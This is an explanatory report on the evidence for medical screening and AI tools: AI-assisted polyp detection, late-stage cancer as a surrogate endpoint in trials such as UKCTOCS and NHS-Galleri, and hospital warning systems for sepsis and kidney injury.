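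An estimate of 11 fewer cancers per 10,000 people is plausible even if removing tiny adenomas prevents none. In the pooled trials, endoscopists using the software found advanced growths in about 120 more people per 10,000. Removing those growths would prevent 11 cancers if one in 11 of these people would otherwise have developed cancer within ten years, which is a plausible share for advanced adenomas. But the estimate of 120 is uncertain, and a later examination might have caught some of the growths in time.

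It is harder to show that using AI to find more polyps prevents deaths, because even colonoscopy screening as a whole has not clearly reduced deaths from bowel cancer in the NordICC trial. At the latest follow-up, 0.41% of people invited to screening and 0.47% of those not invited had died of bowel cancer, a difference that could be due to chance, according to *Colonoscopy lowers CRC incidence but not mortality* from Becker's ASC.

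For colonoscopy after a positive stool test, the simulation predicts about 5 fewer cancers and 82 more people in follow-up per 10,000. That ratio, about 16 extra people in follow-up for each cancer prevented, looks much better, mainly because more than half of these patients need follow-up anyway. However, even this small reduction in cancers is doubtful, because endoscopists in CADILLAC and the Italian trial found no additional advanced growths with the software.

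### A more favourable model

Thiruvengadam and colleagues (2023) estimated much larger benefits for Americans. The table compares their model, which Ekmektzoglou and Rokkas summarise, with the European one.

| | Hassan and colleagues | Thiruvengadam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | One colonoscopy at 60–69 | Repeated colonoscopies from 45 to 75 |
| Follow-up | 10 years | Until death or age 100 |
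| Rise in detection rate | 8 points | 11 points (26% to 37%) |
| Fewer cancers per 10,000 | 11 | 79 |
| Fewer deaths per 10,000 | 2 | 34 |

The longer period probably explains most of the difference in cancers. An average 45-year-old American has about 35 years left to live, so 79 fewer cancers over a lifetime is about 23 per decade. That is about twice the European figure of 11, while the lifetime total is about seven times that figure. The larger rise in the detection rate could account for nearly half of the remaining gap, and repeated examinations with the software may account for much of the rest. This comparison is rough, and running one model with the other's settings would be better.

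Adenomas take years or decades to become cancer, so a ten-year model leaves out some of the benefit of removing them. A lifetime model includes that benefit, but its results depend on what happens to small adenomas over several decades, which is poorly understood.

The American model also starts from a low detection rate. When Thiruvengadam and colleagues assumed that the software helped only endoscopists with detection rates below 25%, it still prevented 67 of the 79 cancers and 28 of the 34 deaths. Most of the predicted benefit therefore came from helping the doctors who found the fewest adenomas. The same software would be much less beneficial at the Taiwanese hospitals, where even the less experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 48% of patients without it.

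Another American model predicted that AI would prevent 7,194 bowel cancers and save $290 million a year. According to *Screening Colonoscopy With Add-On AI Could Save $290 Million a Year*, the model's developers assumed that the software increases detection of high-risk and low-risk adenomas equally. In the pooled trials, the number of adenomas found rose by about a third, but the number of advanced ones by only about 8%. The developers also assumed that cancer prevention keeps rising in proportion to the detection rate.

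### Three panels, three verdicts

In 2025, three expert panels relied on largely the same trials and the same European simulation to decide whether doctors should use the software. A panel convened with the medical journal *The BMJ* made a weak recommendation against routine use, the American association made no recommendation, and the European society made a weak recommendation in favour.

The BMJ panel considered the choice from an individual patient's perspective. In *Computer aided detection and diagnosis of polyps in adult patients undergoing colonoscopy*, Foroutan, Vandvik and colleagues (2025) explain that any benefit was small and uncertain, while many patients would probably face more frequent colonoscopies. The panel also considered anxiety and overdiagnosis, but left costs to a later update.

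The American panel considered costs and the demand for colonoscopies. It also gave the software some credit for finding more adenomas and noted that later versions might work better. AGA's *Use of computer-aided detection systems (CADe) in colonoscopy* calls adenoma detection "an important surrogate outcome". In a GI & Hepatology News article carried by The Hospitalist (2025), Sultan said the panel was uncertain how higher detection would translate into fewer cancers or deaths, and that the simulation depended on many assumptions.

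The European panel voted 13 to 6 in favour. The majority gave more weight to possibly avoiding cancer or death than to the burden of follow-up. The minority thought the benefit too small to justify the extra follow-up and overdiagnosis. The panel limited its advice to people having colonoscopy for screening or to check for new polyps, whereas the BMJ panel also covered people with symptoms.

A few experts served on two of the panels. Sultan, who led the American guideline, was also an author of the BMJ one, so one group overlooking the other's evidence does not explain the different verdicts. Larry Kim, a gastroenterologist who did not work on the American guideline, told GI & Hepatology News that "when evidence for benefit is uncertain, underlying values are critical."

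However, the BMJ and European panels also disagreed about a factual question, whether most well-informed patients would want the software. The European panel believed that most would, and the BMJ panel suggested that most would not. Bretthauer and colleagues report that the BMJ panel had found no studies of patients' preferences about it, so both panels had to guess. Researchers could ask patients after showing them the estimates of 11 cancers, 2 deaths and 635 people in follow-up, and explaining how uncertain the first two are.

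The verdicts differ less in practice than their wording suggests, because a weak recommendation leaves the decision to patients and their doctors. The BMJ panel accepts that some patients may reasonably choose the software where it is available. The case for using it is strongest where endoscopists find few adenomas and where finding a few tiny ones doesn't lead to earlier follow-up.

Better evidence on cancer will take years. A project described by CORDIS, the European Union's research database, plans to follow 40,000 people in the Norwegian and Polish screening programmes for ten years. If doctors used the software for half of them and it cut cancers after colonoscopy from 34 to 23 per 10,000, as the simulation predicts, the study would have only about an even chance of detecting the reduction.

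## Can fewer late-stage cancers stand in for fewer deaths?

Screening trials that measure deaths are slow. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to press release from Grail on full results*, Nitzan Rosenfeld, director of the Barts Cancer Institute in London, estimates that such a trial of a cancer blood test would take close to two decades, by which time the test would probably be obsolete. Researchers have therefore looked for an outcome they can measure sooner, and the leading candidate is a diagnosis of late-stage cancer.

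McGill University's *This Blood Test Screens for Cancer. Should You Vote for It?* describes the usual four stages of cancer. At stage I, the cancer is small and confined to one organ. At stage II, it is larger and may have begun to reach nearby lymph nodes. At stage III, it has grown into nearby tissue, and at stage IV, it has spread to distant parts of the body. "Late-stage" or "advanced" usually means stages III and IV, although the definition varies between trials.

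The argument for using late-stage diagnoses as a surrogate for deaths is that patients whose cancer has spread are much more likely to die of it, and screening is supposed to find cancers before they spread. A test that saves lives should therefore reduce the number of late-stage diagnoses. These diagnoses also come earlier than deaths and are often more numerous. *An Assault On Cancer Screening Will Not Win The War on Cancer*, by GRAIL, a company that sells a cancer blood test, argues that patients shouldn't have to wait "a decade or two" for new tests.

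### The share of cancers found late

Researchers can count late-stage cancers per person in the trial or as a share of all cancers diagnosed, and the two measures can lead to opposite conclusions. In the invented example below, each group contains 10,000 people. Of the patients with late-stage cancers, 70% die, as do 10% of those with dangerous early cancers. Test A only adds overdiagnosed cancers, while test B finds ten cancers early that would otherwise have been found late.

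| | No screening | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late cancers | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Dangerous early cancers | 50 | 50 | 60 |
| Overdiagnosed early cancers | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Share of cancers found late | 50% | 33% | 40% |
| Late cancers per 10,000 people | 50 | 50 | 40 |
| Deaths from the cancer | 40 | 40 | 34 |

Test A saves nobody, but it has a smaller share of cancers found late than test B because the 50 harmless cancers it detects enlarge the denominator. Overdiagnosis can't improve the number of late cancers per 10,000 people, because randomisation fixes that denominator in advance.

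Webb, Berg and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for using potential surrogate endpoints in cancer screening trials*, describe two trials of chest X-rays in which the share of lung cancers that surgeons could not remove fell, but the number of such cancers did not. They also advise against counting early-stage cancers, because overdiagnosis raises that number.

### When fewer late cancers mean fewer deaths

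The number of late-stage cancers would be a perfect surrogate for cancer deaths if it fell whenever deaths fell, and only then. This requires that when screening finds a patient's cancer early, that patient has the same prospects as other patients with early cancer. If the cancer has already spread undetected, or resists treatment at any stage, finding it at stage I changes the recorded stage without changing the patient's outcome.

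Even if the requirement holds, the number of deaths prevented depends on the cancer. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy (2026), in *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint*, set out a model from which we can calculate it. Suppose that without screening a share Pₐ of people have late cancers and a share Pₑ have early ones, and that the probabilities of dying from them are Fₐ and Fₑ. If screening multiplies the number of late cancers by θ and turns the rest into ordinary early cancers, the proportional reduction in deaths is

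(1 − θ) × Pₐ(Fₐ − Fₑ) / (PₐFₐ + PₑFₑ).

The table applies this formula to a 20% reduction in late cancers (θ = 0.8), using values that Sasieni and colleagues based loosely on past trials.

| Cancer | Patients who die if late / early | Early cancers per late cancer | Reduction in deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lung | 90% / 10% | 0.5 | 17% |
| Prostate | 28% / 4% | 3 | 12% |
| Ovary | 70% / 25% | 0.4 | 11% |
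| Bowel | 65% / 20% | 1 | 11% |
| Breast | 40% / 10% | 2 | 10% |
| Liver | 95% / 85% | 0.75 | 1% |

In this model, liver cancer is so deadly at every stage that finding it earlier hardly helps. For a test that looks for many cancers at once, we therefore can't infer much about deaths from the total number of late-stage cancers unless we know which types became less common at that stage. Better treatment changes the figures too. Webb and colleagues note that survival with advanced prostate cancer has improved markedly in recent years, so avoiding a late diagnosis now prevents fewer deaths.

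### Ovarian cancer screening

People who distrust late-stage endpoints often cite UKCTOCS, the UK Collaborative Trial of Ovarian Cancer Screening. Between 2001 and 2005, researchers randomly assigned more than 200,000 postmenopausal women aged 50 to 74 to three groups. Half had no screening, a quarter had a yearly ultrasound scan, and a quarter had a yearly blood test for CA-125, a protein that many ovarian tumours release. An algorithm compared each tested woman's CA-125 level with her earlier results, and those at raised risk had repeat tests and scans.

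Screening ended in 2011, and Menon, Gentry-Maharaj and colleagues (2021) reported the results in *The Lancet* after a median follow-up of 16 years. The figures include fallopian tube cancers.

| | Blood test | Ultrasound | No screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 50,625 | 50,623 | 101,314 |
| Diagnosed | 522 (1.03%) | 517 (1.02%) | 1,016 (1.00%) |
| Died of the cancer | 296 (0.58%) | 291 (0.57%) | 619 (0.61%) |

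Compared with no screening, the blood test led to 47% more stage I cancers and 25% fewer stage IV cancers. The total number of diagnoses per woman hardly changed, so overdiagnosis was not the main reason for this shift. Yet neither the blood test nor ultrasound screening clearly reduced deaths. After about 11 years, the estimated reduction with the blood test was 15%, which could have been due to chance, and by the final analysis it was only about 4%. Surgeons also operated on about 490 women in the blood test group and 1,630 in the ultrasound group whose ovaries turned out to be normal or to have only benign growths.

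The 25% reduction covers only stage IV, so this result is weaker evidence against the surrogate than it appears. Stages III and IV together fell by 10%, with a confidence interval from a 21% reduction to a 2% increase. With the ovarian cancer values in the table above, 10% fewer late-stage cancers would mean only about 6% fewer deaths. The observed 4% is close to that, and its rough confidence interval runs from a 17% reduction to a 10% increase. UKCTOCS could therefore have produced these results even if late-stage cancer were a perfect surrogate. The cancers found earlier may also have been just as deadly as they would have been if found later, and the trial data can't distinguish between these explanations.

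Sasieni and colleagues also reject the claim that UKCTOCS disproves the surrogate, and point out that the stage IV analysis was post hoc, meaning the researchers had not planned it before seeing the data. Stage IV alone was clearly a poor guide in this trial, since a reader who saw only that result would have expected many fewer deaths.

### Comparing past trials

Statisticians usually test a surrogate by checking, across many trials, whether those with the largest effect on the surrogate also had the largest effect on deaths. Three teams did this for late-stage cancer and reached different conclusions. Dai, Luebeck and colleagues (2024) analysed 33 trials and reported a strong association across cancer types. Feng, Zahed and colleagues (2024) analysed 39 and concluded that the surrogate may suit some cancers but not others. They found a correlation of 0.92 for lung cancer but only 0.39 for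 bowel cancer (interval −0.27 to 0.80). Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025) analysed 57 trials, the most of the three, and discussed why the results differed. The teams had chosen different trials, defined advanced stage differently, and handled the timing of diagnoses and deaths differently.

Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy suspected that the method itself was also at fault. They simulated trials of screening for six cancers, with sizes and cancer rates similar to those in Feng and colleagues' collection. In one scenario, screening prevented deaths only by preventing late-stage cancer, so the surrogate was valid. In another, screening found cancers at an earlier stage but patients were as likely to die as before, so the surrogate was useless. In a third, the surrogate was valid but the screening test did nothing. For each scenario, they calculated the correlation across trials between the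 effect on late-stage cancer and the effect on deaths.

| | Valid surrogate, effective screening | Useless surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Lung | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| Ovary | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Bowel | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Prostate | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Liver | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Breast | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Prostate, short follow-up | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| All combined | 0.61 | 0.41 |

A useless surrogate for lung cancer had a higher correlation than a valid one for breast cancer. In the scenario where screening had no effect, the combined correlation was 0.63, slightly higher than when screening worked.

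Across trials, chance can make the effects on late-stage cancers and deaths rise and fall together even when screening prevents no deaths. Suppose a test moves a fifth of late cancers to an earlier stage without saving anyone. In some trials, the screened group will happen to include fewer people with aggressive cancers, so it will have fewer late diagnoses and fewer deaths. In others it will include more, and both numbers will be higher. Chance also weakens the correlation for a valid surrogate, because deaths are few and their number varies a lot from trial to trial.

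Feng and colleagues' correlation of 0.92 for lung cancer is encouraging because it is close to what we would expect from a valid surrogate. Their result for bowel cancer fits either scenario.

The simulation also shows why researchers want to use late-stage cancer as a surrogate. When screening worked, trials had on average a 76% chance of detecting the effect on late-stage cancer but only a 37% chance of detecting the effect on deaths. A trial that finds fewer late-stage cancers and no clear reduction in deaths may have been too small or too short.

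A fitted line distinguished valid surrogates from useless ones better than a correlation did. The researchers used the line to predict how a 15% reduction in late-stage cancers would affect deaths. The upper limit of the confidence interval for the mortality ratio averaged 0.93 with a valid surrogate, which indicates a benefit, and 1.03 with a useless one, which is consistent with no benefit. For liver cancer, the upper limit was 1.03 even with a valid surrogate.

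But no analysis of past trials can guarantee that a surrogate will work for a new test. Sasieni and colleagues give the example of attendance. In a set of otherwise similar trials of an effective test, deaths would fall in proportion to the number of people who attended, so attendance would look like an excellent surrogate. If hospitals in a new trial took so long to follow up abnormal results that all the patients developed symptoms first, though, screening would save nobody, even if nearly everyone attended.

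### Testing the assumptions directly

Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy propose checking each link between stage and death separately. Before a trial, researchers would use cancer registries to confirm that patients with early-stage cancer survive much longer and that late-stage cancers cause a large share of the deaths. They would also run the new test on people newly diagnosed in ordinary care, and follow them to see whether the early-stage cancers it detects are deadlier than those it misses. If they are, the trial should use deaths predicted from both stage and test result instead of counting late-stage cancers.

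If the trial then found a benefit on the surrogate and the expected benefits outweighed the harms and costs, a pilot programme could begin before the results on deaths arrived. Researchers would compare survival among patients whose cancers were found by screening, patients whose cancers were found between screens, and patients who had not been screened. They would also check that patients with screen-detected cancers received prompt and proper treatment. Meanwhile, they would continue to count deaths in the trial.

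The proposal improves on correlations because it tests the weakest assumption without waiting decades. But a programme may be hard to stop once it has started, and Japan's neuroblastoma screening ran for almost twenty years. Sasieni and colleagues also acknowledge that the suggested pass marks are arbitrary. For example, the test would pass one check if detectable cancers had less than 1.2 times the death rate of undetectable ones at the same stage.

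Sasieni and Duffy both declared relevant interests. Sasieni is a paid member of GRAIL's scientific advisory board and the lead statistician of NHS-Galleri, the largest trial to use late-stage cancer as its main endpoint. Duffy is a lead statistician on two breast screening trials that use advanced stage as a surrogate.

### A blood test for many cancers

NHS-Galleri tested Galleri, GRAIL's blood test, in England's National Health Service. When cells die, they release fragments of DNA into the blood. These fragments carry chemical tags called methyl groups, whose patterns are unusual in cancer cells and differ between organs. The laboratory reads the tags on fragments from more than 100,000 regions of the genome, which contain over a million places where a tag can occur (Alexander, Lin and colleagues, 2023, *Analytical validation of a multi-cancer early detection test with cancer signal origin*).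 A machine-learning classifier then uses the pattern to predict whether cancer is present and, if so, where in the body it began.

*Opportunities for Early Cancer Detection*, a review of such tests, reports that the developers trained an early version of the classifier on 1,531 samples from people with cancer and 1,521 from people without, and checked it on another 1,264. According to *Transforming the landscape of early cancer detection using blood tests*, the cancer samples came from newly diagnosed patients who had not yet been treated. The label was therefore a diagnosis, which didn't distinguish dangerous cancers from harmless ones. The test may still detect dangerous cancers more often, because tumours that release a lot of DNA tend to be more aggressive.

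In that early check, the test detected 76.4% of cancers in a group of 12 types, such as lung, bowel, ovarian and pancreatic cancer. In NHS-Galleri it detected 54.7% of cancers of the same types. Cancers in recently diagnosed patients are easier to detect because they were already large or troublesome enough for doctors to find. The test is weakest on early-stage cancers, which are the ones screening is meant to find. *Early detection of multiple cancers* cites a later validation study in which the test found only 16.8% of stage I cancers.

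### What NHS-Galleri found

Sasieni, Johnson and colleagues published the main results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in September 2026, in *Impact of Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test on Late-Stage Cancer Diagnosis*. GRAIL funded the trial and shared responsibility for its design and analysis with a Cancer Research UK trials unit. About 142,000 people aged 50 to 77 gave blood at up to three yearly visits. (The paper reports 142,250 people randomised, while The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint* reports 142,942 enrolled.) The laboratory tested the blood of a randomly chosen half and stored the rest. Nurses contacted only the people with positive results, so the other participants didn't know which group they were in.

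The primary endpoint was the rate of stage III and IV cancers among the 12 types, which together cause more than 60% of cancer deaths. The planners had expected it to fall by about 20%. Instead, 706 people in the tested group and 688 in the control group were diagnosed with one of these late-stage cancers, a rate ratio of 1.03 (confidence interval 0.92 to 1.14). The test reduced late-stage cancer by at most 8% over this period, and may not have reduced it at all.

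The stages moved in different directions. The counts below differ slightly from the primary analysis, which handled people with more than one cancer differently.

| 12 cancer types | Tested | Control | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage I–II | 647 | 559 | 88 more |
| Stage III | 360 | 287 | 73 more |
| Stage IV | 341 | 394 | 53 fewer |
| Late share of staged cancers | 52% | 55% | 3 points lower |

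The last row shows the denominator problem in a real trial. The share of cancers found at a late stage fell, although the number of late-stage cancers rose.

Neal, Dolly and colleagues (2026) reported in *Performance of a multi-cancer early detection test* (*Nature Medicine*) that 1,801 of 197,146 tests over three rounds were positive, and that 937 of those led to a cancer diagnosis within about a year.

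| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | All rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 99.56% | 99.60% | 99.50% | 99.55% |
| Positive predictive value | 58.0% | 50.4% | 45.8% | 52.0% |
| Sensitivity, all cancers | 37.2% | 27.1% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
| Sensitivity, 12 types | 63.4% | 47.6% | 50.7% | 54.7% |

The specificity is impressive for a test of this kind, and more than half of those who tested positive had cancer. The test also correctly predicted the origin of 87% of the cancers it found, which helps doctors decide where to look. But sensitivity ranged from 89% for cancers of the liver and bile duct to 2.5% for melanoma. Only 39% of the cancers the test found were at stage I or II, compared with 67% of those it missed, so it could still find cancer too late to help many patients.

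Screening of all kinds found 1,173 cancers in the tested group and 290 in the control group. The trial's organisers describe this as four times as many, but the total number of people diagnosed with cancer differed much less, at 3,637 in the tested group and 3,400 in the control group. Galleri found 937 of the cancers in the tested group. Compared with the control group, the tested group had 646 fewer cancers found outside screening and 54 fewer found by existing screening programmes. That leaves roughly a quarter of the 937, or 237 cancers, with no counterpart in the control group so far. Chance could move this surplus by about 160 in either direction. Apart from chance, it reflects earlier diagnosis, overdiagnosis or both.

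### Why did stage III increase?

The investigators think that many of the extra stage III cancers were either progressing to stage IV or similar to cancers in the control group that had not yet caused symptoms. Harpal Kumar, GRAIL's chief scientific officer, gives the same explanation in LabMedica's *GRAIL Presents Full Results from NHS-Galleri Trial at ASCO 2026* (2026). The timing partly supports this. The ratio for stage III and IV together was 1.19 in the first round, when the test could find a backlog of cancers, 0.95 in the second and 0.88 in the third. For stage IV alone it was 0.91, 0.78 and 0.74. The investigators argue that the later rounds are a better guide to an established programme, where most people have had the test before.

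This argument is reasonable, but there is little evidence for it. The falls in combined late-stage cancer in the second and third rounds could both be due to chance, and the investigators analysed the second round separately only after seeing the data. A shift from stage IV to stage III also can't explain the whole pattern. Even if all 53 missing stage IV cancers had been found at stage III instead, another 20 at stage III and 88 at stages I and II would remain unexplained.

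The overall reduction in stage IV diagnoses was 14% for the 12 types, with a confidence interval from 26% to almost zero, and 11% for all cancers that doctors routinely stage. The NHS-Galleri website quotes Charles Swanton, one of the trial's leaders, as saying that a secondary goal showed "a greater than 20% reduction in stage 4 cancers", but that is true only of the later rounds. If the overall reduction is real, it amounts to one fewer stage IV diagnosis for about every 1,300 people offered three yearly tests. This could still be worthwhile, because treatment is more likely to cure stage III cancer than stage IV. But UKCTOCS found a larger reduction in stage IV without a clear effect on deaths.

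Emergency diagnoses fell by 21%, from 286 to 225. The drop is encouraging because patients diagnosed in an emergency tend to do badly, but lead time alone could produce it. Someone who already knows about a cancer from a blood test can't be diagnosed with it later in an emergency department.

Richard Houlston of the Institute of Cancer Research told the Science Media Centre that the researchers had presented their findings "far more positively than the overall results justify". He called GRAIL's explanation of the stage III increase speculative and saw no basis for using the test across the population. *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports that an editorial published with the trial gave "an unambiguous 'no'" when addressing whether the test was ready for population-wide screening. Anthony Letai, director of the US National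 Cancer Institute, also thinks the data don't support widespread use, according to The Cancer Letter's *Letai* (2026).

Rosenfeld was more hopeful and found the trend across rounds exciting, but he warned that people who interpret results in hindsight may be "moving the goal posts". He also said the trial would have left doubts even if it had met its goal, because it did not measure deaths.

### Aggressive cancers and overdiagnosis

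The investigators doubt that overdiagnosis explains many of the extra early cancers. They argue that tumours that release DNA into the blood tend to be aggressive, and cite research in which patients with positive tests survived about as long as the average patient. If a large share of these patients had harmless tumours, the group should have lived longer.

If the test mainly finds aggressive tumours, overdiagnosis is less of a worry, but the early-stage cancers it finds may be deadlier than other early-stage cancers. Moving a diagnosis from stage IV to stage II would then save fewer lives than usual. Webb and colleagues raise this possibility, although the evidence comes only from blood taken after diagnosis. Sasieni, Brentnall and Duffy accept that a surrogate based on stage alone would probably overestimate the benefit of such tests. They still expect some reduction in deaths whenever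 late-stage cancer falls, provided that, among people whose cancers the test can detect, those diagnosed early do better than those diagnosed late. Overdiagnosis is still possible, because some participants in their seventies would have died of something else first.

Past screening trials offer little help with this problem. In The Cancer Letter's *Pooled analysis questions reliability of an endpoint used in multi-cancer detection trials*, a researcher involved in Feng and colleagues' analysis says the analysis covered five cancer types. Multi-cancer tests also find many others, and the researcher says nobody knows how late-stage diagnoses of those cancers relate to deaths. GRAIL replied that the analysis concerned single-cancer tests, and it stood by its endpoint.

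Computer models had predicted better results than the NHS-Galleri trial found. One, described by epocrates' *multi cancer early detection test improves patient outcomes study finds*, forecast that if tumours grew fast, yearly testing would reduce late-stage diagnoses by 49% and five-year mortality by 21%. *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points* modelled three yearly rounds and predicted 6% to 23% fewer late-stage cancers and 6% to 9% lower five-year cancer mortality. Only the lower end of the late-stage range fits the trial's result. The trial's investigators say their own planning model predicted a larger and quicker shift in stage than occurred.

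The trial may also have delayed care for people outside it. Mann and colleagues (2026) compared the 8 English regions that took part with the other 13 and linked participation to somewhat longer waits for patients with suspected cancer. The delays were modest, according to epocrates. Late-stage diagnoses and deaths among participants would not fully capture the effect of these delays, because longer waits also affect patients who never joined the trial.

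### When the deaths will be counted

The investigators plan to repeat the stage analysis with another 12 months of data. If Kumar is right, more late-stage cancers should have appeared in the control group by then. They also plan to test the stored first blood samples of control participants who later developed cancer. This will show how many of those cancers Galleri would have found, which they can compare with the number diagnosed after a positive first test in the screened group. As with MASAI, a lasting gap would point to overdiagnosis, although the comparison covers only three to four years and some lead times may be longer.

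The investigators will analyze cancer deaths three and six years after the trial's last visits, which took place around July 2024, so the data will be complete in about mid-2027 and mid-2030. The trial was not designed to be large enough to detect a reduction in deaths, so an unclear result in 2027 would not prove that the test fails to save lives. The investigators would still need the later analysis or a larger trial to find out.

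## Do AI warnings of sepsis and other hospital emergencies help patients?

Trials of hospital warning systems can count deaths within weeks, rather than the years needed in trials of cancer screening, because the patients are already ill. Few researchers had tried this until recently. Topol notes in *When medical AI is lifesaving* (2024) that none of the 88 earlier randomised trials of medical AI had deaths as its primary outcome.

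Many warning systems look for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors treat it with antibiotics and intravenous fluids. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) cites research that links each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality, so a few hours' warning could be valuable.

### From the health record to an alert

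The Epic Sepsis Model is part of the health-record software that Epic Systems sells to American hospitals. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient, using information such as age, vital signs, laboratory results and medicines. When a score crosses the threshold that the hospital has chosen, the software alerts a doctor or nurse, who decides whether to examine the patient, order tests or start treatment.

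Health records reflect what doctors think as well as how patients are. When a record includes a blood culture, which tests for bacteria in the blood, it is usually because someone suspected an infection. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of about 42.9 million hospital stays. In that analysis, models that used only administrative data and records of staff activity, without vital signs, laboratory results or notes, predicted outcomes almost as well as published models that used full records.

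The labels also depend on what doctors suspect. Under the usual research definition, a patient has sepsis if organ function has worsened around the time of a suspected infection, and "suspected" means a doctor ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. A patient with sepsis that nobody suspects is therefore labeled "no sepsis". If the model flags this patient and the staff ignore the alert, researchers will count a false positive, even though a warning could help this patient most.

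Accuracy also depends on what researchers count as one prediction. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of Epic's model. At Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, the AUROC was 0.90 when each hospital visit counted once and 0.76 when every score counted separately. Counting by visit gives the model credit for a single high score at any time before sepsis, even days before. It also makes short visits easy to classify correctly, because a patient who goes home after a few hours has few scores that could cross the threshold.

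### Lead time over the doctor

Developers often report how many hours before the event an alert came. Yang and colleagues divide this lead time into two parts:

alert to event = alert to recognition + recognition to event.

Recognition is when the staff first suspect the problem. Researchers can't observe this directly, so they use a proxy, such as the first order for a blood culture. For example, a doctor might order a culture at 10:00 for a patient who meets the criteria for sepsis at 16:00.

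| | Early alert | Late alert |
|---|---|---|
| Software sends the alert | 08:00 | 10:15 |
| Doctor orders a culture | 10:00 | 10:00 |
| Patient meets the sepsis criteria | 16:00 | 16:00 |
| Alert to event | 8 h | 5 h 45 min |
| Alert to recognition | 2 h | −15 min |
| Recognition to event | 6 h | 6 h |

Both alerts came hours before the event, but the doctor learned nothing new from the late one. The software may have sent it because the culture order had appeared in the record. If the laboratory had been slow and the result that completed the criteria had not arrived until 19:00, both lead times to the event would have been three hours longer, but neither alert would have been more useful.

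A model can have a high AUROC even if it only repeats what doctors already suspect. If doctors ordered a culture for every patient who would develop sepsis and for nobody else, a model that copied their orders would have a perfect AUROC and hours of lead time, but every alert would come after the doctor had suspected sepsis. Yang and colleagues use a case like this to prove that neither measure shows whether a model alerts staff before they suspect sepsis. The usual checks for leaked data wouldn't catch the problem, because the order was already in the record when the model used it. The proof doesn't show how often real models behave this way, so researchers have to test each one.

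### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021, outside researchers who tested it on 38,455 hospital stays found an AUROC of 0.63. The model caught 33% of sepsis cases and had a positive predictive value of 12%, according to *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*.

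Yang and colleagues describe a 2024 study that examined the timing of a model's sepsis scores. The AUROC was 0.62 when the researchers used all scores from before patients met the sepsis criteria. When they excluded scores that came after the first sign that doctors were planning treatment, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. The model's first version included antibiotics among its inputs, which may explain part of this drop. But the excluded scores were also those closest to the event, when sepsis is probably easier to predict, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the model's reliance on doctors' decisions.

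Epic released the second version in November 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it using data from their own past patients. According to the company, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it by August 2025, but more than 100 organisations still used the first version.

Wong and colleagues studied 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They assumed that doctors had recognised sepsis by the time of the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (lactate rises in severe sepsis). The last three rows of the table use a threshold that catches 60% of sepsis cases.

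| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC before sepsis criteria | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before recognition | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Median lead time to sepsis criteria | 7.3 h | 10.3 h | 1.9 h | 4.2 h |
| Median lead time over recognition | 7.1 h | 3.4 h | 1.4 h | 3.2 h |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The AUROC hardly changed, so the second version seems to depend much less on doctors' orders than the first. It also outperformed the first on the same patients at every site. In Oregon, however, the median lead time fell by two thirds, and for a quarter of the patients counted there, the alert came at almost the same time as the doctors' orders.

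Even the lead times measured against doctors' recognition are probably too long, because they cover only patients whose alert came before the orders. The hospitals were also using the alerts in patient care, so an alert may have prompted some of the orders that the researchers counted as the doctors' own recognition. Yang and colleagues recommend measuring lead time while the software runs silently, so that alerts can't influence the orders.

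### Kidney alerts that did not help

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that causes no symptoms at first and that doctors often miss. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up alert in 6,030 patients at six hospitals in Connecticut and Rhode Island. The software used no AI, only a simple rule based on creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail. For a randomly chosen half of the patients, the alert appeared whenever a doctor or other staff member who could order treatment opened the patient's record. For the others, the software recorded the alert without showing it.

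Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the others. The confidence interval runs from a 7% reduction in risk to a 13% increase. Doctors did notice the alerts. They recorded the kidney injury for 70% of patients in the alert group and 63% of the others, and ordered intravenous fluids for 38.4% and 34.8% respectively.

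At the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of the patients with alerts died (15.6%), compared with 33 of those without (8.6%). At the four teaching hospitals, slightly fewer patients with alerts died, but the difference could be due to chance. Wilson and colleagues had planned to compare individual hospitals and grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the data, which makes the result less reliable. The deaths at the non-teaching hospitals are still a serious concern, because the trial was approved as a minimal-risk study and enrolled patients without asking for their consent, partly on the grounds that an alert was unlikely to affect their welfare.

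Nobody knows why more patients died. Wilson told Medical Xpress that doctors might be giving too much fluid or getting distracted, but that there was no "one clear culprit" (*Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks*, 2021). The changes in care the researchers measured did not appear to explain the deaths.

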